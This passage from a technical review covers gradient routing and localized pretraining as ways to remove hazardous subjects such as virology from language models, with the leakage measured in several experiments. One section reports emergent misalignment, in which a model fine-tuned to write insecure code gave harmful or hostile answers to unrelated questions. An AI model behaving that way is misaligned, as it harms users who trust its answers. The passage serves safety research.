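He and Su also updated ResNet-152, a pretrained image classifier, on a photograph of a tabby cat. The prediction for a tiger cat changed about 15 times as much as the prediction for a warplane, with a divergence (a measure of how far the predicted probabilities moved) of 0.03 against 0.002. The result depended on how similar the images were to the network. Comparing raw pixels would have predicted the opposite, because the warplane image was closer to the tabby cat by that measure. When they repeated the test with 50 tabby cats, tiger cats again changed significantly more in a rank test, but the average they give for their ratio was higher for warplanes (6.6) than for tiger cats (4.4), so the typical size of the effect is unclear.

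The similarity a network learns can also be quite coarse. He and Su used the changes in predictions to sort unlabeled images into two groups. With a two-layer network, they reached 89 percent accuracy on the digits 5 and 9, compared with 56 percent for a standard clustering method and 59 percent when the network started from random weights. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, reached 98 percent on 5 and 9 but just under 70 percent on 4 and 9, which was the best result for that pair. For pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the best results were between 54 and 63 percent, where guessing would give 50.

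Until an update on one example affects related examples more than unrelated ones, unlabeled texts train both regions without any help from the labeled ones, so the timing of this effect matters for localized training. *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021) reports that in classification it appears very early, long before the network reaches its final accuracy.

### What carries over, and for how long

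Ren's digit experiment shows that an update on one example can worsen a model's prediction on a similar one. A training step on an image of a 4 helped the network recognize a 4, but it also raised the probability the network gave to "4" when shown a 9, making it worse at recognizing the 9. Its prediction for an image of a 0 barely changed. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a similar effect may cause some hallucinations after fine-tuning, when a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another.

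Ren's thesis also summarizes joint work that sorts pairs of training examples by their effect on each other. In some pairs, the examples are interchangeable, so a learner needs only one of them. In others, they have almost no effect on each other, and in contradictory pairs, learning one example lowers the model's confidence on the other. Absorption needs unlabeled texts that are at least partly interchangeable with labeled ones. If most of the texts a filter misses neither affect the labeled texts nor are affected by them, the forget region won't help with those missed texts.

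In another experiment, Ren trained a small network to classify a set of points, some of which were mislabeled. Early in training, updates on neighboring points moved the network's predictions for the mislabeled points towards the right class. Once the network had learned the neighbors, their errors were close to zero, so training on them no longer shifted those predictions. Updates on each mislabeled point's own label then moved its prediction towards the wrong class.

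The same two influences act on the magazine profile. Updates on labeled papers can reduce the model's loss on the profile, but only while the model still has something to learn from those papers. After that, the model has to learn whatever is unique to the profile, such as a fact that no labeled paper contains, from updates on the profile itself, and these can reach the shared region. Absorption should therefore work best for what the profile has in common with the labeled papers.

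### Predicting carry-over from representations

Computing gradients for every pair of documents in a corpus is far too expensive, so researchers look for cheaper predictors. The obvious candidate is the model's internal representation, the list of activations it produces for a text. For one layer of weights at one position in the text, the gradient is the activations entering the layer combined with the error signal coming back to it. The inner product of two such gradients is

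(similarity of the activations) × (similarity of the error signals)

If two texts' activations have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and their error signals have a similarity of 0.1, their gradients have a similarity of only 0.09. Two texts may therefore have almost the same activations but produce different weight updates, because different words follow them.

*GradientSpace* (2025) compares 500 pairs of sentences in the language model Llama 2 7B and finds that the similarity of their embeddings (vectors that summarize their meaning) correlates poorly with the similarity of their gradients. The gradients covered only the small set of weights added in a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Other internal quantities may track gradient similarity better. *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Vision Language Models via Cross Modal Alignment Trajectories* (2025) proves that, in models that process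 images and text, examples with similar patterns of attention between the two also have similar gradients, as long as the loss has only slight curvature during fine-tuning.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether a model's representations predict how training on one example affects its answers on another. Mehri and Schütze took relations that models already know, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, so that the answer for Paris might change from "Europe" to "crab". They fine-tuned a model on some of the places, without stating the rule, and checked whether it also answered "crab" for Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the original answer from the model's activations.

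This readability strongly predicted how well the new labels spread. Across 70 relations, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for the number of answers and training subjects, how often the subjects occur in pretraining text, and how well the model could recall the original fact. Recall alone was a weaker predictor (0.63 to 0.74). When a model gave Munich the wrong animal, the continent corresponding to that animal was among the linear classifier's top three answers more often than chance would explain.

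A developer could in principle use such a classifier to check whether a model represents plain-language virology and technical virology in the same way. But Mehri and Schütze included at least four training subjects for every answer, so no answer was missing entirely, and their result mainly applies to random gaps. They also started from pretrained models, whereas a model at the start of localized pretraining has no useful representations to examine, and after training it is too late to change the labels. A smaller model trained on the same corpus might serve as a guide, but nobody has shown that its representations would predict absorption in the larger one.

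Researchers also compare whole networks with scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, they make a table of how similar it represents every pair of examples in a test set, and then measure how closely the two tables agree:

CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ × ‖K₂‖)

K₁ and K₂ are the two tables after centering, ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ is the sum of their entrywise products, and ‖K₁‖ and ‖K₂‖ are their norms. A score of 1 means both networks arrange the examples in the same pattern, apart from overall scale. A high score between a localized model and an ordinary one would suggest that routing has done little to change how the model organizes its subject matter.

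CKA doesn't measure where a network stores knowledge. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the score, so two networks could score 1 even if one stores virology in the forget region and the other stores it in the shared region. CKA also leaves out the error signals, so it can't show whether learning one text would lower the loss on another. To find out where the knowledge is, a researcher has to delete a region or measure the gradients in each region separately.

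### When retain data teach the concept

Similarity can also work against localization, because training on retain data may enable the shared region to handle forget data. Cloud and colleagues found a clear case with an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers (the encoding) and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. They trained an autoencoder with a 32-number encoding on only the handwritten digits 5 to 9. They then froze the encoder and trained a new decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from half of the encoding. The new decoder reconstructed 0 to 4 as accurately as 5 to 9, even though the encoder had not been trained on 0 to 4.

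Perfect filtering of the digits 0 to 4 did not remove the encoder's ability to encode them, probably because all digits consist of similar strokes and curves. An encoder that can encode an 8 has most of what it needs to encode a 3.

Cloud and colleagues then trained on all ten digits and tried to confine 0 to 4 to one half of the encoding and 5 to 9 to the other. Routing alone did not achieve this, so they had to add an L1 penalty, which raises the loss in proportion to the absolute size of every number in the encoding. A feature survives only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty, so the encoder tends to drop information from each half that the digits routed there don't need. The table shows the average error per pixel when a new decoder reconstructs images from the half meant for 5 to 9. An error of about 0.3 on the digits 0 to 4 means the decoder produces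 almost the same blur for each of them.

| Training of the encoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Only 5–9, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only 5–9, L1 penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| All digits, penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| All digits, routing, no penalties | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| All digits, routing and penalties | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The two routed versions in the table used a separate decoder for each group of digits during training. With a single decoder, routing with penalties gave almost the same result as with separate decoders (0.32 and 0.08), but routing without penalties gave 0.32 on both groups. That half of the encoding was therefore of little use for any digit. A smaller penalty, on correlations between the two halves, helped but was not essential.

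In a variant closer to the situation with missing labels, Cloud and colleagues let the digits 0 to 4 update both halves and restricted only 5 to 9. The half meant for 5 to 9 still reconstructed 0 to 4 worse than its own digits, with an error of 0.23 against 0.13. But they had also raised the L1 penalty on that half to almost seven times its usual strength, which by itself would push features into the other half. The result shows that localization is possible without restricting every example, but it can't separate the effect of routing from that of the unequal penalty.

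Cloud and colleagues call the separation of digits "unnatural" and say it requires heavy regularization. With other settings, the split was still measurable but less striking. They repeated the experiment on photographs from CIFAR-100, with the 100 classes split in half. Routing and an L1 penalty again localized each half strongly, but accuracy fell significantly, which they attribute to the routing. Virology and railway history probably share fewer specialized features than a 3 and an 8 do, but the overlap between virology and the rest of biology may be much closer to that between the digits.

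### Narrow fine-tuning that spreads widely

So far, carry-over has mostly stayed close to the training examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a case where it went much further. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, and gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0 percent for the original model. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

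*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code written for an educational purpose. The educational code was just as flawed, and only the reason for writing it had changed. Similarity between the texts can't explain this, since insecure code resembles other insecure code far more than it resembles advice on daily life. Apparently, something the code implied about its writer's intentions spread.

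*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the spread of misalignment to a small set of directions in the model's activations that exist before fine-tuning and relate to the character the model adopts. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model without any fine-tuning produced up to 45.4 percent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. As with Mehri and Schütze's relations, the structure already in the model seems to determine how new learning spreads.

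In the same persona experiments, removing those directions from the weight gradients instead of the activations made almost no difference, leaving misalignment at 26.6 percent. Localized training freezes whole parameters, a stronger intervention, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it suggests that limiting how the weights change may not stop a model from using a feature it already has. A developer who starts routing gradients in a finished model could face this problem with virology, because the relevant features would already exist outside the forget region.

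Researchers disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces it but finds it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and argues that some of the reported behavior may reflect artifacts of the data and the tests. Changes in gradient norms (the lengths of the gradients) also did not reliably coincide with changes in behavior.

Narrow fine-tuning may also exaggerate how far learning normally spreads. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and finds that training shifted their activations even on the first few words of unrelated web pages. In a model trained on false facts about baking, the shift corresponded to words about cooking. When every training example shares a theme, a constant shift towards that theme lowers the loss on all of them,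 and there are no other examples to counteract it. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift. Pretraining data are always mixed in this way, so the effects of labels on virology papers will probably spread less far during pretraining than the insecure-code experiments might suggest.

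## Pretraining experiments with labels missing at random

Researchers have tested absorption in three experiments that trained language models from scratch with some of the labels removed at random. The experiments used different concepts, forms of localized training and measures of success. In all three, deleting the forget region removed more of the concept than data filtering did with the same incomplete labels. Alex Cloud co-wrote all three papers, so these are not independent replications.

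### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues ran the first experiment on the children's stories described earlier. They trained an eight-layer model with 28 million parameters for one pass over 400,000 stories. Stories that mention a tree, a forest or a woodland made up 20 percent of the data. The researchers wanted the model to predict these stories badly and all other stories well.

They call the procedure Expand, Route, Ablate. To expand the model, they added 64 neurons to the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, in each of the first five layers. These 320 neurons were the forget region. They then routed gradients token by token. In labeled forget stories, they updated the whole model as usual on words that are just as common in other stories. On words typical of forget stories, they reduced or reversed the update to the original neurons in those five layers.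 The added neurons always learned at the full rate.

The weights they list for common tokens imply the following multipliers on the updates to the original neurons:

| Word | Uses per 10,000 tokens, forget stories | Uses per 10,000 tokens, retain stories | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| tree | 99.5 | 0.0 | −0.75 |
| bird | 73.1 | 18.7 | 0.27 |
| flew | 10.3 | 3.6 | 0.67 |
| walked | 9.7 | 4.5 | 0.84 |
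| mom | 23.4 | 38.2 | 0.99 |

A negative multiplier reverses the updates to the original neurons, so training on a labeled story makes them worse at predicting "tree". The last three layers had no mask and learned normally from every story.

Unlabeled forget stories counted as retain stories, which in this design train the entire model, including the added neurons. The neurons that had learned from labeled stories about trees therefore also took part in predicting the unlabeled ones, as absorption requires. After training, Cloud and colleagues deleted the added neurons and repaired some of the damage by training on 64 retain stories, usually for at most two steps.

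They compared this procedure with three alternatives, varying the share of forget stories that were labeled, and trained at least five models for each setting. For data filtering, they trained a new model without the labeled forget stories. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a conventional unlearning method, trains a finished model to produce meaningless activations on forget data while keeping its activations on retain data the same. In DEMix, each layer has one MLP (called an expert) for retain stories and another for forget stories, and the removal step deletes the forget experts.

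Expand, Route, Ablate increased the loss on forget stories the most whenever some labels were missing, and its loss was still the highest after retraining on 64 forget stories. With complete labels, RMU produced the highest loss at first, but retraining reversed most of the increase, and data filtering then had the highest loss. Localized training therefore worked better than filtering only when the filter missed some forget stories, as expected.

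The model's loss on retain stories rose in proportion to the amount of data routed, so a developer with more labels would get a worse model. In their post introducing the method, Cloud and colleagues write that the drop in performance remained significant even after careful tuning, which they take as a hint of a flaw in how they applied the method.

The ablated model's writing suggests that its high loss on forget stories has causes besides missing knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained more models on 1.6 million stories and had them continue the sentence "Once upon a time, there was a big oak tree." A model that had never seen a forget story wrote fluently, but treated the oak tree as a character named Bob who goes to a store for thread. The ablated model produced broken sentences about birds, an ostrich and an ice cream truck. It did much better with a story about a girl named Lily, although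 it sometimes dropped words, as in a toy found "under a big, and the boy was very happy". If deletion had only removed what the model knew about trees, it would presumably have written something more like the story about Bob.

The reversed updates make the result harder to interpret. Suppose that the gradient for "tree" is the same in labeled and unlabeled stories, and that a share *p* of the forget stories has labels. Compared with ordinary training, the average update to the original neurons is then

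(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−0.75) = 1 − 1.75*p*

With half the labels this is only 0.125, and with 57 percent it is zero. Training on the labeled stories could therefore cancel most of what the original neurons learn about the word from the unlabeled ones, even if the added neurons absorbed nothing.

Cloud and colleagues were concerned about a related effect, in which the original neurons suppress the routed words and the added neurons compensate. Their preliminary measurements suggest that this does not explain the result. Compared with a model trained without forget stories, the ablated models had a higher loss on forget tokens that had not been routed and a lower loss on routed tokens. Still, a cleaner test of absorption would use a mask that blocks updates without ever reversing them.

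### Why separate experts failed

DEMix failed whenever some of the forget stories were unlabeled. Deleting its forget experts lowered the loss on forget stories, because the retain experts predicted those stories better. The forget experts had learned only from labeled forget stories, while the retain experts had learned from the unlabeled ones and from the much larger retain set.

This failure has two causes, only one of which concerns absorption. DEMix processes an unlabeled story with the retain experts alone, so they learn all of it, as they would under data filtering.

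The other cause is that each expert has to learn basic language separately, and a forget expert has little text to learn it from. Roland and colleagues found that DEMix does badly even when every label is present. They trained small models on about two million short stories sorted into 48 topics, four of which had their own experts. To compare the models, they used the compute ratio:

compute ratio = training the baseline needed to reach the tested model's loss / the baseline's full training

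The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data. A compute ratio of 0.5 means the tested model predicts as well as the baseline did halfway through training. DEMix scored only 0.25 on the general stories and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep, so a lack of absorption can't fully explain its failure in the earlier experiment.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues used a mask that blocks updates without reversing them. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), is the scheme from the virology example. Texts in the forget class update only the forget region, texts in the retain class update only the shared region, and unlabeled texts update both.

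To test the method with missing labels, they removed Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters. They had Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, translate an entire collection of simple English stories into Spanish. The English text had 466 million tokens and the Spanish had 718 million, because the tokenizer splits Spanish words into more pieces. Training made one pass over the text in both languages. In each layer, the forget region held one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units. The embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) were trained on both languages, since many tokens occur only in Spanish.

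With complete labels, the forget class held all the Spanish stories, the retain class held a random quarter of the English stories, and the unlabeled class held the rest of the English stories. Shilov and colleagues then treated a random share of the Spanish stories as undiscovered and moved them from the forget class to the unlabeled class, where the forget region could help predict them. They moved none to the retain class, where the forget region is off and the shared region would have had to learn the Spanish by itself.

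With data filtering, the loss on Spanish dropped sharply as soon as a few Spanish stories got through, but with SGTM it fell much more slowly. When 1 percent of the Spanish was undiscovered, the ablated model's loss on Spanish was almost as high as that of a model never trained on Spanish. SGTM did better than Cloud and colleagues' earlier version of gradient routing whatever share of the Spanish was undiscovered, with a higher loss on Spanish and a lower loss on English.

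Before measuring these losses, Shilov and colleagues added one trained number per vocabulary token to each model's output. Without this adjustment, a model that gives all Spanish words extremely low probabilities could seem to have lost more knowledge than it did.

SGTM did slightly worse on English than data filtering. With 1 percent of the Spanish undiscovered, its final English performance was about the same as the filtered model's after 80 percent of its training. The filtered run skipped the labeled Spanish, so it used only about 470 million tokens, compared with 1.2 billion for SGTM. For a developer who only needs the model without Spanish, SGTM therefore takes about two and a half times as much training and gives slightly worse English.

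### Measuring leakage

A difference in loss doesn't show how much Spanish the shared region has learned, so Shilov and colleagues converted losses into amounts of text. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish and measured each model's loss on Spanish. From the resulting curve, they estimated how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to match the ablated one. This gives a precise definition of leakage:

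leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss / undiscovered Spanish tokens

With 20 percent of the Spanish undiscovered, the SGTM model had trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without a label. After ablation, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen about 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067

or about 0.7 percent. To do equally well, a filter could have missed only 0.13 percent of all the Spanish text, whereas the labels in this run missed 20 percent. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent for undiscovered shares of up to 40 percent.

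Leakage is measured as a fraction of the text, not of what a model learns from it. A model learns the most from its first examples of a language, because these already contain the most common words and endings many times. A model may therefore learn far more from the first 0.7 percent of the Spanish text than 0.7 percent of what it could learn from all of it.

The measurement also has errors in both directions. The embeddings stay in the model after ablation, and they were trained partly on labeled Spanish stories. The formula attributes all of the ablated model's performance on Spanish to the undiscovered stories, so the embeddings' contribution makes leakage look larger than it is. But if ablation damages the model in other ways, the loss on Spanish rises and leakage looks smaller. Shilov and colleagues also left out the output adjustment here to keep the comparison between model sizes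 simple. It's hard to say how this affects the figures, because ordinary models trained on very little Spanish also give Spanish words very low probabilities.

Shilov and colleagues compared four model sizes between 8 million and 64 million parameters, and larger models leaked less at every undiscovered share tested. The forget region always had one attention head and 64 hidden units per layer, so its share of the hidden units fell from an eighth in the smallest model to a thirty-second in the largest. Evidently, a region can absorb most of a concept even when it is a small part of the network.

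However, the amount of training text also grew about eightfold between the smallest model and the largest. If the same number of Spanish tokens had leaked in every model, leakage would have fallen to about an eighth just because the undiscovered text had grown. The trend is encouraging for a developer comparing localized training with filtering at a given size, but it doesn't show that the shared region of a larger model contains less knowledge of Spanish. All of these models are also tiny by current standards.

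Spanish is probably an easy concept to absorb. Almost every word of an unlabeled Spanish story identifies it as Spanish, which gives features in the forget region many cues to respond to. Spanish also made up 60 percent of the training text. Even with 40 percent of the Spanish unlabeled, the forget region could learn from about 430 million labeled tokens, far more than a developer is likely to have for a rare and dangerous subject.

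### False alarms and confident mistakes

A real classifier also flags harmless texts by mistake. To study both kinds of error, Shilov and colleagues simulated classifiers that caught different shares of the Spanish stories and wrongly flagged different shares of the English ones. Data filtering discards the wrongly flagged stories. SGTM trains on them but updates only the forget region, so deleting that region later removes much of what the model learned from them.

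Data filtering removed Spanish as well as SGTM only when the classifier caught every Spanish story. Otherwise, SGTM removed more, as measured by a higher loss on Spanish, and its advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40 and 80 percent of the stories. Filtering did better on English for most combinations of classifier errors, but its lead shrank as the classifier got worse. SGTM therefore makes the most sense when the classifier is mediocre, because its advantage in removing Spanish is larger and its disadvantage on English is smaller.

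Even in this analysis, the retain class contained no mislabeled texts, because Shilov and colleagues used the true labels to choose the 10 percent of English stories in it. In practice, a developer would have to use a classifier for this too, and it would put some forget texts in the retain class.

If 1 percent of the 144 million undiscovered tokens had gone to the retain class, the shared region would have learned from them about as much as in ordinary training, because the forget region would have been off. That would have added roughly 1.44 million tokens' worth of Spanish, more than the 965,000 that leaked from the whole undiscovered set. The low leakage thus depends on a retain class that is almost free of forget data. Developers can probably come close to this by including only obviously harmless texts, because the class can be small.

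### Separate modules with half the labels

Children's stories and whole languages are not much like the subjects that developers want to remove. Roland and colleagues came closer with a method they call gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). It adds a small extra MLP, called a module, to every layer for each subject. The output of the expanded MLP is

output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*x*) + … + *m*₄ × module₄(*x*)

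where *x* is the input, the core is the layer's main MLP, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core and the rest of the network form the shared region, and each module is a separate forget region. Unlike DEMix, GRAM keeps the core on for every text, so the modules don't have to learn basic language by themselves.

When the model trains on a labeled virology text, the core and the virology module are both on. The module always learns from the text, and the core learns from it with a probability that Roland and colleagues set to 0.5 in their experiments on real subjects. The core always learns from general text. In a fifth of the general-text batches, one randomly chosen module is also on and learning, so that the core works well with or without the modules.

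Letting labeled texts update the shared region improves the model but weakens removal. Roland and colleagues measured this with complete labels on the stories sorted by topic. The compute ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.69 to 0.89 on the removed topics when labeled texts always updated the shared region instead of never updating it.

The main experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. Each subject made up about 0.25 percent of the data, which is much more realistic than 20 percent for tree stories or 60 percent for Spanish. With complete labels, GRAM removed the subjects about as well as data filtering did.

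For the test with missing labels, Roland and colleagues used a model half that size, with 400 million parameters, and scaled the data down to match. They removed the labels from half of the training data, including the general text. Whenever the model trained on unlabeled text, the core and all four modules were active, and training updated all of them.

They compared GRAM with data filtering and with a version of LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In the LoRA version, a model first trains on general text. Its parameters then stay fixed while small sets of added weights are trained on the individual subjects, and the developer can leave out any of these sets later. Both alternatives treat unlabeled text as general text, so the unlabeled virology papers train the part of the model that the developer keeps.

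With all four modules deleted, GRAM's average compute ratio on the four subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both data filtering and LoRA. These are averages over three training runs, with margins of error of about 0.01. With complete labels, LoRA had removed the subjects about as well as GRAM, but using all four sets of added weights at once made its predictions worse, which didn't happen with GRAM's modules. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and data filtering 0.99.

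GRAM's result is surprising because its shared region had more opportunities to learn the four subjects than the filtered model did. The filtered model trained on the unlabeled half of the forget data. GRAM's shared region trained on that half and, with a probability of 0.5, on each labeled text too. That amounts to three quarters of the forget data, before accounting for GRAM sampling the labeled texts three or four times as often as usual. GRAM's advantage was that a module trained on the same subject was on whenever the shared region learned from a forget text. The result fits the absorption hypothesis, though some of the difference could come from damage caused by deleting the modules.

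A model learns a lot from general text that helps with any subject. In the experiment on stories sorted by topic, filtered models still scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen. The lowest score that removal can achieve is therefore well above zero and depends on the data, so a compute ratio of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60 percent of the knowledge remains, and it isn't comparable with Shilov and colleagues' leakage of 0.7 percent.

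To get good results with half the labels, Roland and colleagues had to reduce the core to 95 percent of the size of an ordinary MLP, and each module from 10 percent to 1.25 percent. The larger modules may have caused problems because all the modules are on for unlabeled text, nearly all of which is general, so the core can come to rely on them. Something similar happened in the experiment on stories sorted by topic when one module was on for every batch of general text. The compute ratio on general stories fell to 0.79 after the modules were removed. Smaller modules limit how much the core can depend on them, but a developer might have to find the right size by trial and error.

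The drop in performance on general text is also hard to judge. A reference model trained with perfect filtering scored only 0.92, well below the 0.99 of the model whose filter missed half the forget data. Roland and colleagues think this is probably because knowledge of the four subjects helps with general text, but the effect seems large given that those subjects make up just 1 percent of the data. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a tiny difference in loss can become a noticeable difference in compute ratio. The gap between 0.96 and 0.99 may not mean much for the same reason.

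In their post about the work, Roland and colleagues write that the modules unrelated to a text learn far less from it than the relevant module does. The half-labeled test doesn't establish this, because they always deleted all four modules together. The result would have been the same if the nuclear physics module had learned some virology from unlabeled papers. This makes no difference for a public model without any of the four subjects, but it would matter to a developer who wants to give a physics laboratory the nuclear physics module and withhold virology.

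### What random omission can show

In all three experiments, the remaining labels still covered practically every kind of forget example. Cloud and colleagues had about 80,000 forget stories. If only ten of them shared a plot, and half of all the labels were missing at random, the chance that all ten had lost their labels would be 1 in 1,024. Similarly, the labeled Spanish stories must have contained almost every word and verb form that occurred often in the undiscovered ones.

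The tests on forget data have the same limit. Cloud and colleagues defined a forget story as one that contains any of six words, so a story about an oak and its branches counted as a retain story if it used none of those words. The measured removal therefore does not show whether the model also lost what it had learned from such stories. In the other two experiments, the test texts came from the same sources as the labeled ones.

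## Pretraining experiments in which only some kinds of example are labeled

Some earlier pretraining experiments had labels that missed whole kinds of example, although Ward and colleagues contrast the systematic blind spots of their monitors with the random label noise of earlier work. Cloud and colleagues labeled single words and looked for effects on related words. Shilov and colleagues labeled encyclopedia articles about biology and left the biology in other articles unlabeled. A developer who labels data with a keyword list or a topic classifier faces much the same situation.

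### One word: California

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and 20 layers on educational web pages. The layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers, one per dimension, that each layer reads and adds to. Whenever the next token was "California", they set the gradients of all dimensions but one to zero in 13 of the layers, so what those layers learned from predicting the word went into the weights that write to that one dimension. Training went on as usual when the model had to predict any other token, even if "California" appeared earlier in the passage.

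The model scores each token by taking the inner product of the token's output vector with the final residual stream. To find out what the chosen dimension had come to represent, the researchers ranked all tokens by how closely their output vectors aligned with it. "California" came first, followed by a variant and a fragment of the same word, and then by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona, Sacramento and "Los", none of which they had routed.

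The top 300 tokens also include Hollywood, Schwarzenegger and "almonds", along with a few that have no obvious connection to California, such as "parsed" and "timeout". Massachusetts ranks above Fresno, and Japan above Berkeley. The order seems to depend more on whether a word could replace "California" in a sentence than on how closely it relates to California.

The list may not show redirected learning, because ordinary language models also give "California" and "Oregon" similar output vectors, since the two words occur in similar sentences. Suppose routing gives California's vector a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the chosen dimension, and Oregon's vector has a similarity of 0.6 with California's. Oregon's similarity with the dimension should then be about 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, whereas an unrelated word in a model with a thousand dimensions would typically have about 0.03. Oregon would rank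 near the top of the list even if the model stored almost all its information about Oregon elsewhere.

The ranking is still weak evidence for part of the absorption hypothesis. An entry in Oregon's output vector grows mainly when the corresponding dimension is active in passages where "Oregon" comes next. So the routed dimension probably did help predict other states, as the second step of absorption requires. The ranking can't show the third step, which is that the other dimensions learned less about Oregon as a result.

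Cloud and colleagues also steered the model by adding a fixed number to the dimension while it generated text. Four of the five steered samples mention California, compared with none of the five unsteered ones. One steered sample begins, "The California wine industry is the third largest industry in Florida." Changing one number was enough, although steering usually means changing the whole list. But pushing an ordinary model along California's output vector would probably produce similar text, so the samples don't settle the question either.

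One test would be to train a control model without routing. If its output vectors for Oregon, Colorado and Texas were just as close to California's, the list would mostly reflect ordinary word similarity. A better test would be to delete the dimension from both models and compare how much the loss rises on "Oregon" and on equally common, unrelated words. If routing had redirected what the model learned about Oregon, deletion would raise the loss on "Oregon" much more in the routed model than in the control. Cloud and colleagues report neither test, though they count the experiment among their examples of absorption.

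### Twenty words from virology

In a larger experiment, Cloud and colleagues did delete the forget region. They trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text. They added about half of a collection of biology papers from WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge, so that the model would see some virology. The labels covered only 20 tokens, including "virus", "influenza", "herpes" and "PCR", as well as broader words such as "cell", "gene" and "tumor".

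The forget region was 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. On the 20 tokens, the mask multiplied updates to the other hidden units in those layers by a very slightly negative number. This number was so close to zero that it effectively blocked the updates, which avoided the problem of reversed updates in the experiment on children's stories. Every other token, including the rest of each virology paper, trained the whole model as usual.

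After training, they deleted the 80 units per layer and trained the model on about 4 million tokens of general web text to repair the damage. They then retrained it for 20 steps on two examples from the virology papers and recorded the lowest loss it reached:

| Test text | Loss before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
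| Virology papers without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Deletion initially raised the loss more on general text than on virology. The deleted units had been learning from all kinds of text, and the rest of the network had come to depend on them. An increase of 1.9 means that the probability of the correct token typically fell to about a seventh. The damage at this stage was general, with no sign of localization.

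The order reversed after the repair. Compared with the model before deletion, the typical probability of the correct token was 3 percent lower on general text and 17 percent lower on virology, even though the model had just been retrained on two virology examples.

Nearly all of the final increase in loss on virology papers comes from words that had trained the whole network normally. Leaving out the 20 routed tokens, as in the second row of the table, reduces the increase only from 0.182 to 0.171. This rules out the possibility that the model only became bad at predicting routed words such as "virus" and "RNA", and it is the experiment's main evidence that the effect of routing spread beyond the labels.

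But the repair itself could also explain the result. It used general web text, so it probably restored the model's predictions on web text better than its predictions on academic papers of any kind. The loss on geology papers, for example, might also have ended up 0.17 above its original value. Cloud and colleagues report no test on unrelated specialist text, which is the most important missing control. They also don't report routing 20 unrelated words, or deleting the same units from a model trained without routing, although they ran that second control for the children's stories.

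The experiment has no data-filtering baseline, so it's unclear whether an increase of 0.182 is large or small. Building one would have required turning 20 words into a rule for discarding documents, and a rule based on "cell" would discard a lot of harmless text.

### Biology articles on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues compared localized training with filtering, using labels that missed biology content in articles on other topics. They used SGTM, the masking method from the Spanish experiment, to train a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They labeled each article with whichever of 64 topics Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest. Articles labeled biology contained 3.7 percent of the tokens, or about 137 million.

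An article on malaria may explain the parasite's life cycle in detail, but it gets no biology label if it scores highest for medicine. The labels therefore systematically miss biology in articles that score highest for another subject.

The comparison included a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and Earth and the environment. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the models trained on filtered data processed more text on the remaining subjects. Shilov and colleagues then measured the loss on biology, on the three adjacent subjects, and on general knowledge, which covered culture, geography, history and society.

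They converted each loss into a compute penalty, which is one minus the compute ratio. A penalty of 99 percent means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 1 percent of the compute. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| Method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
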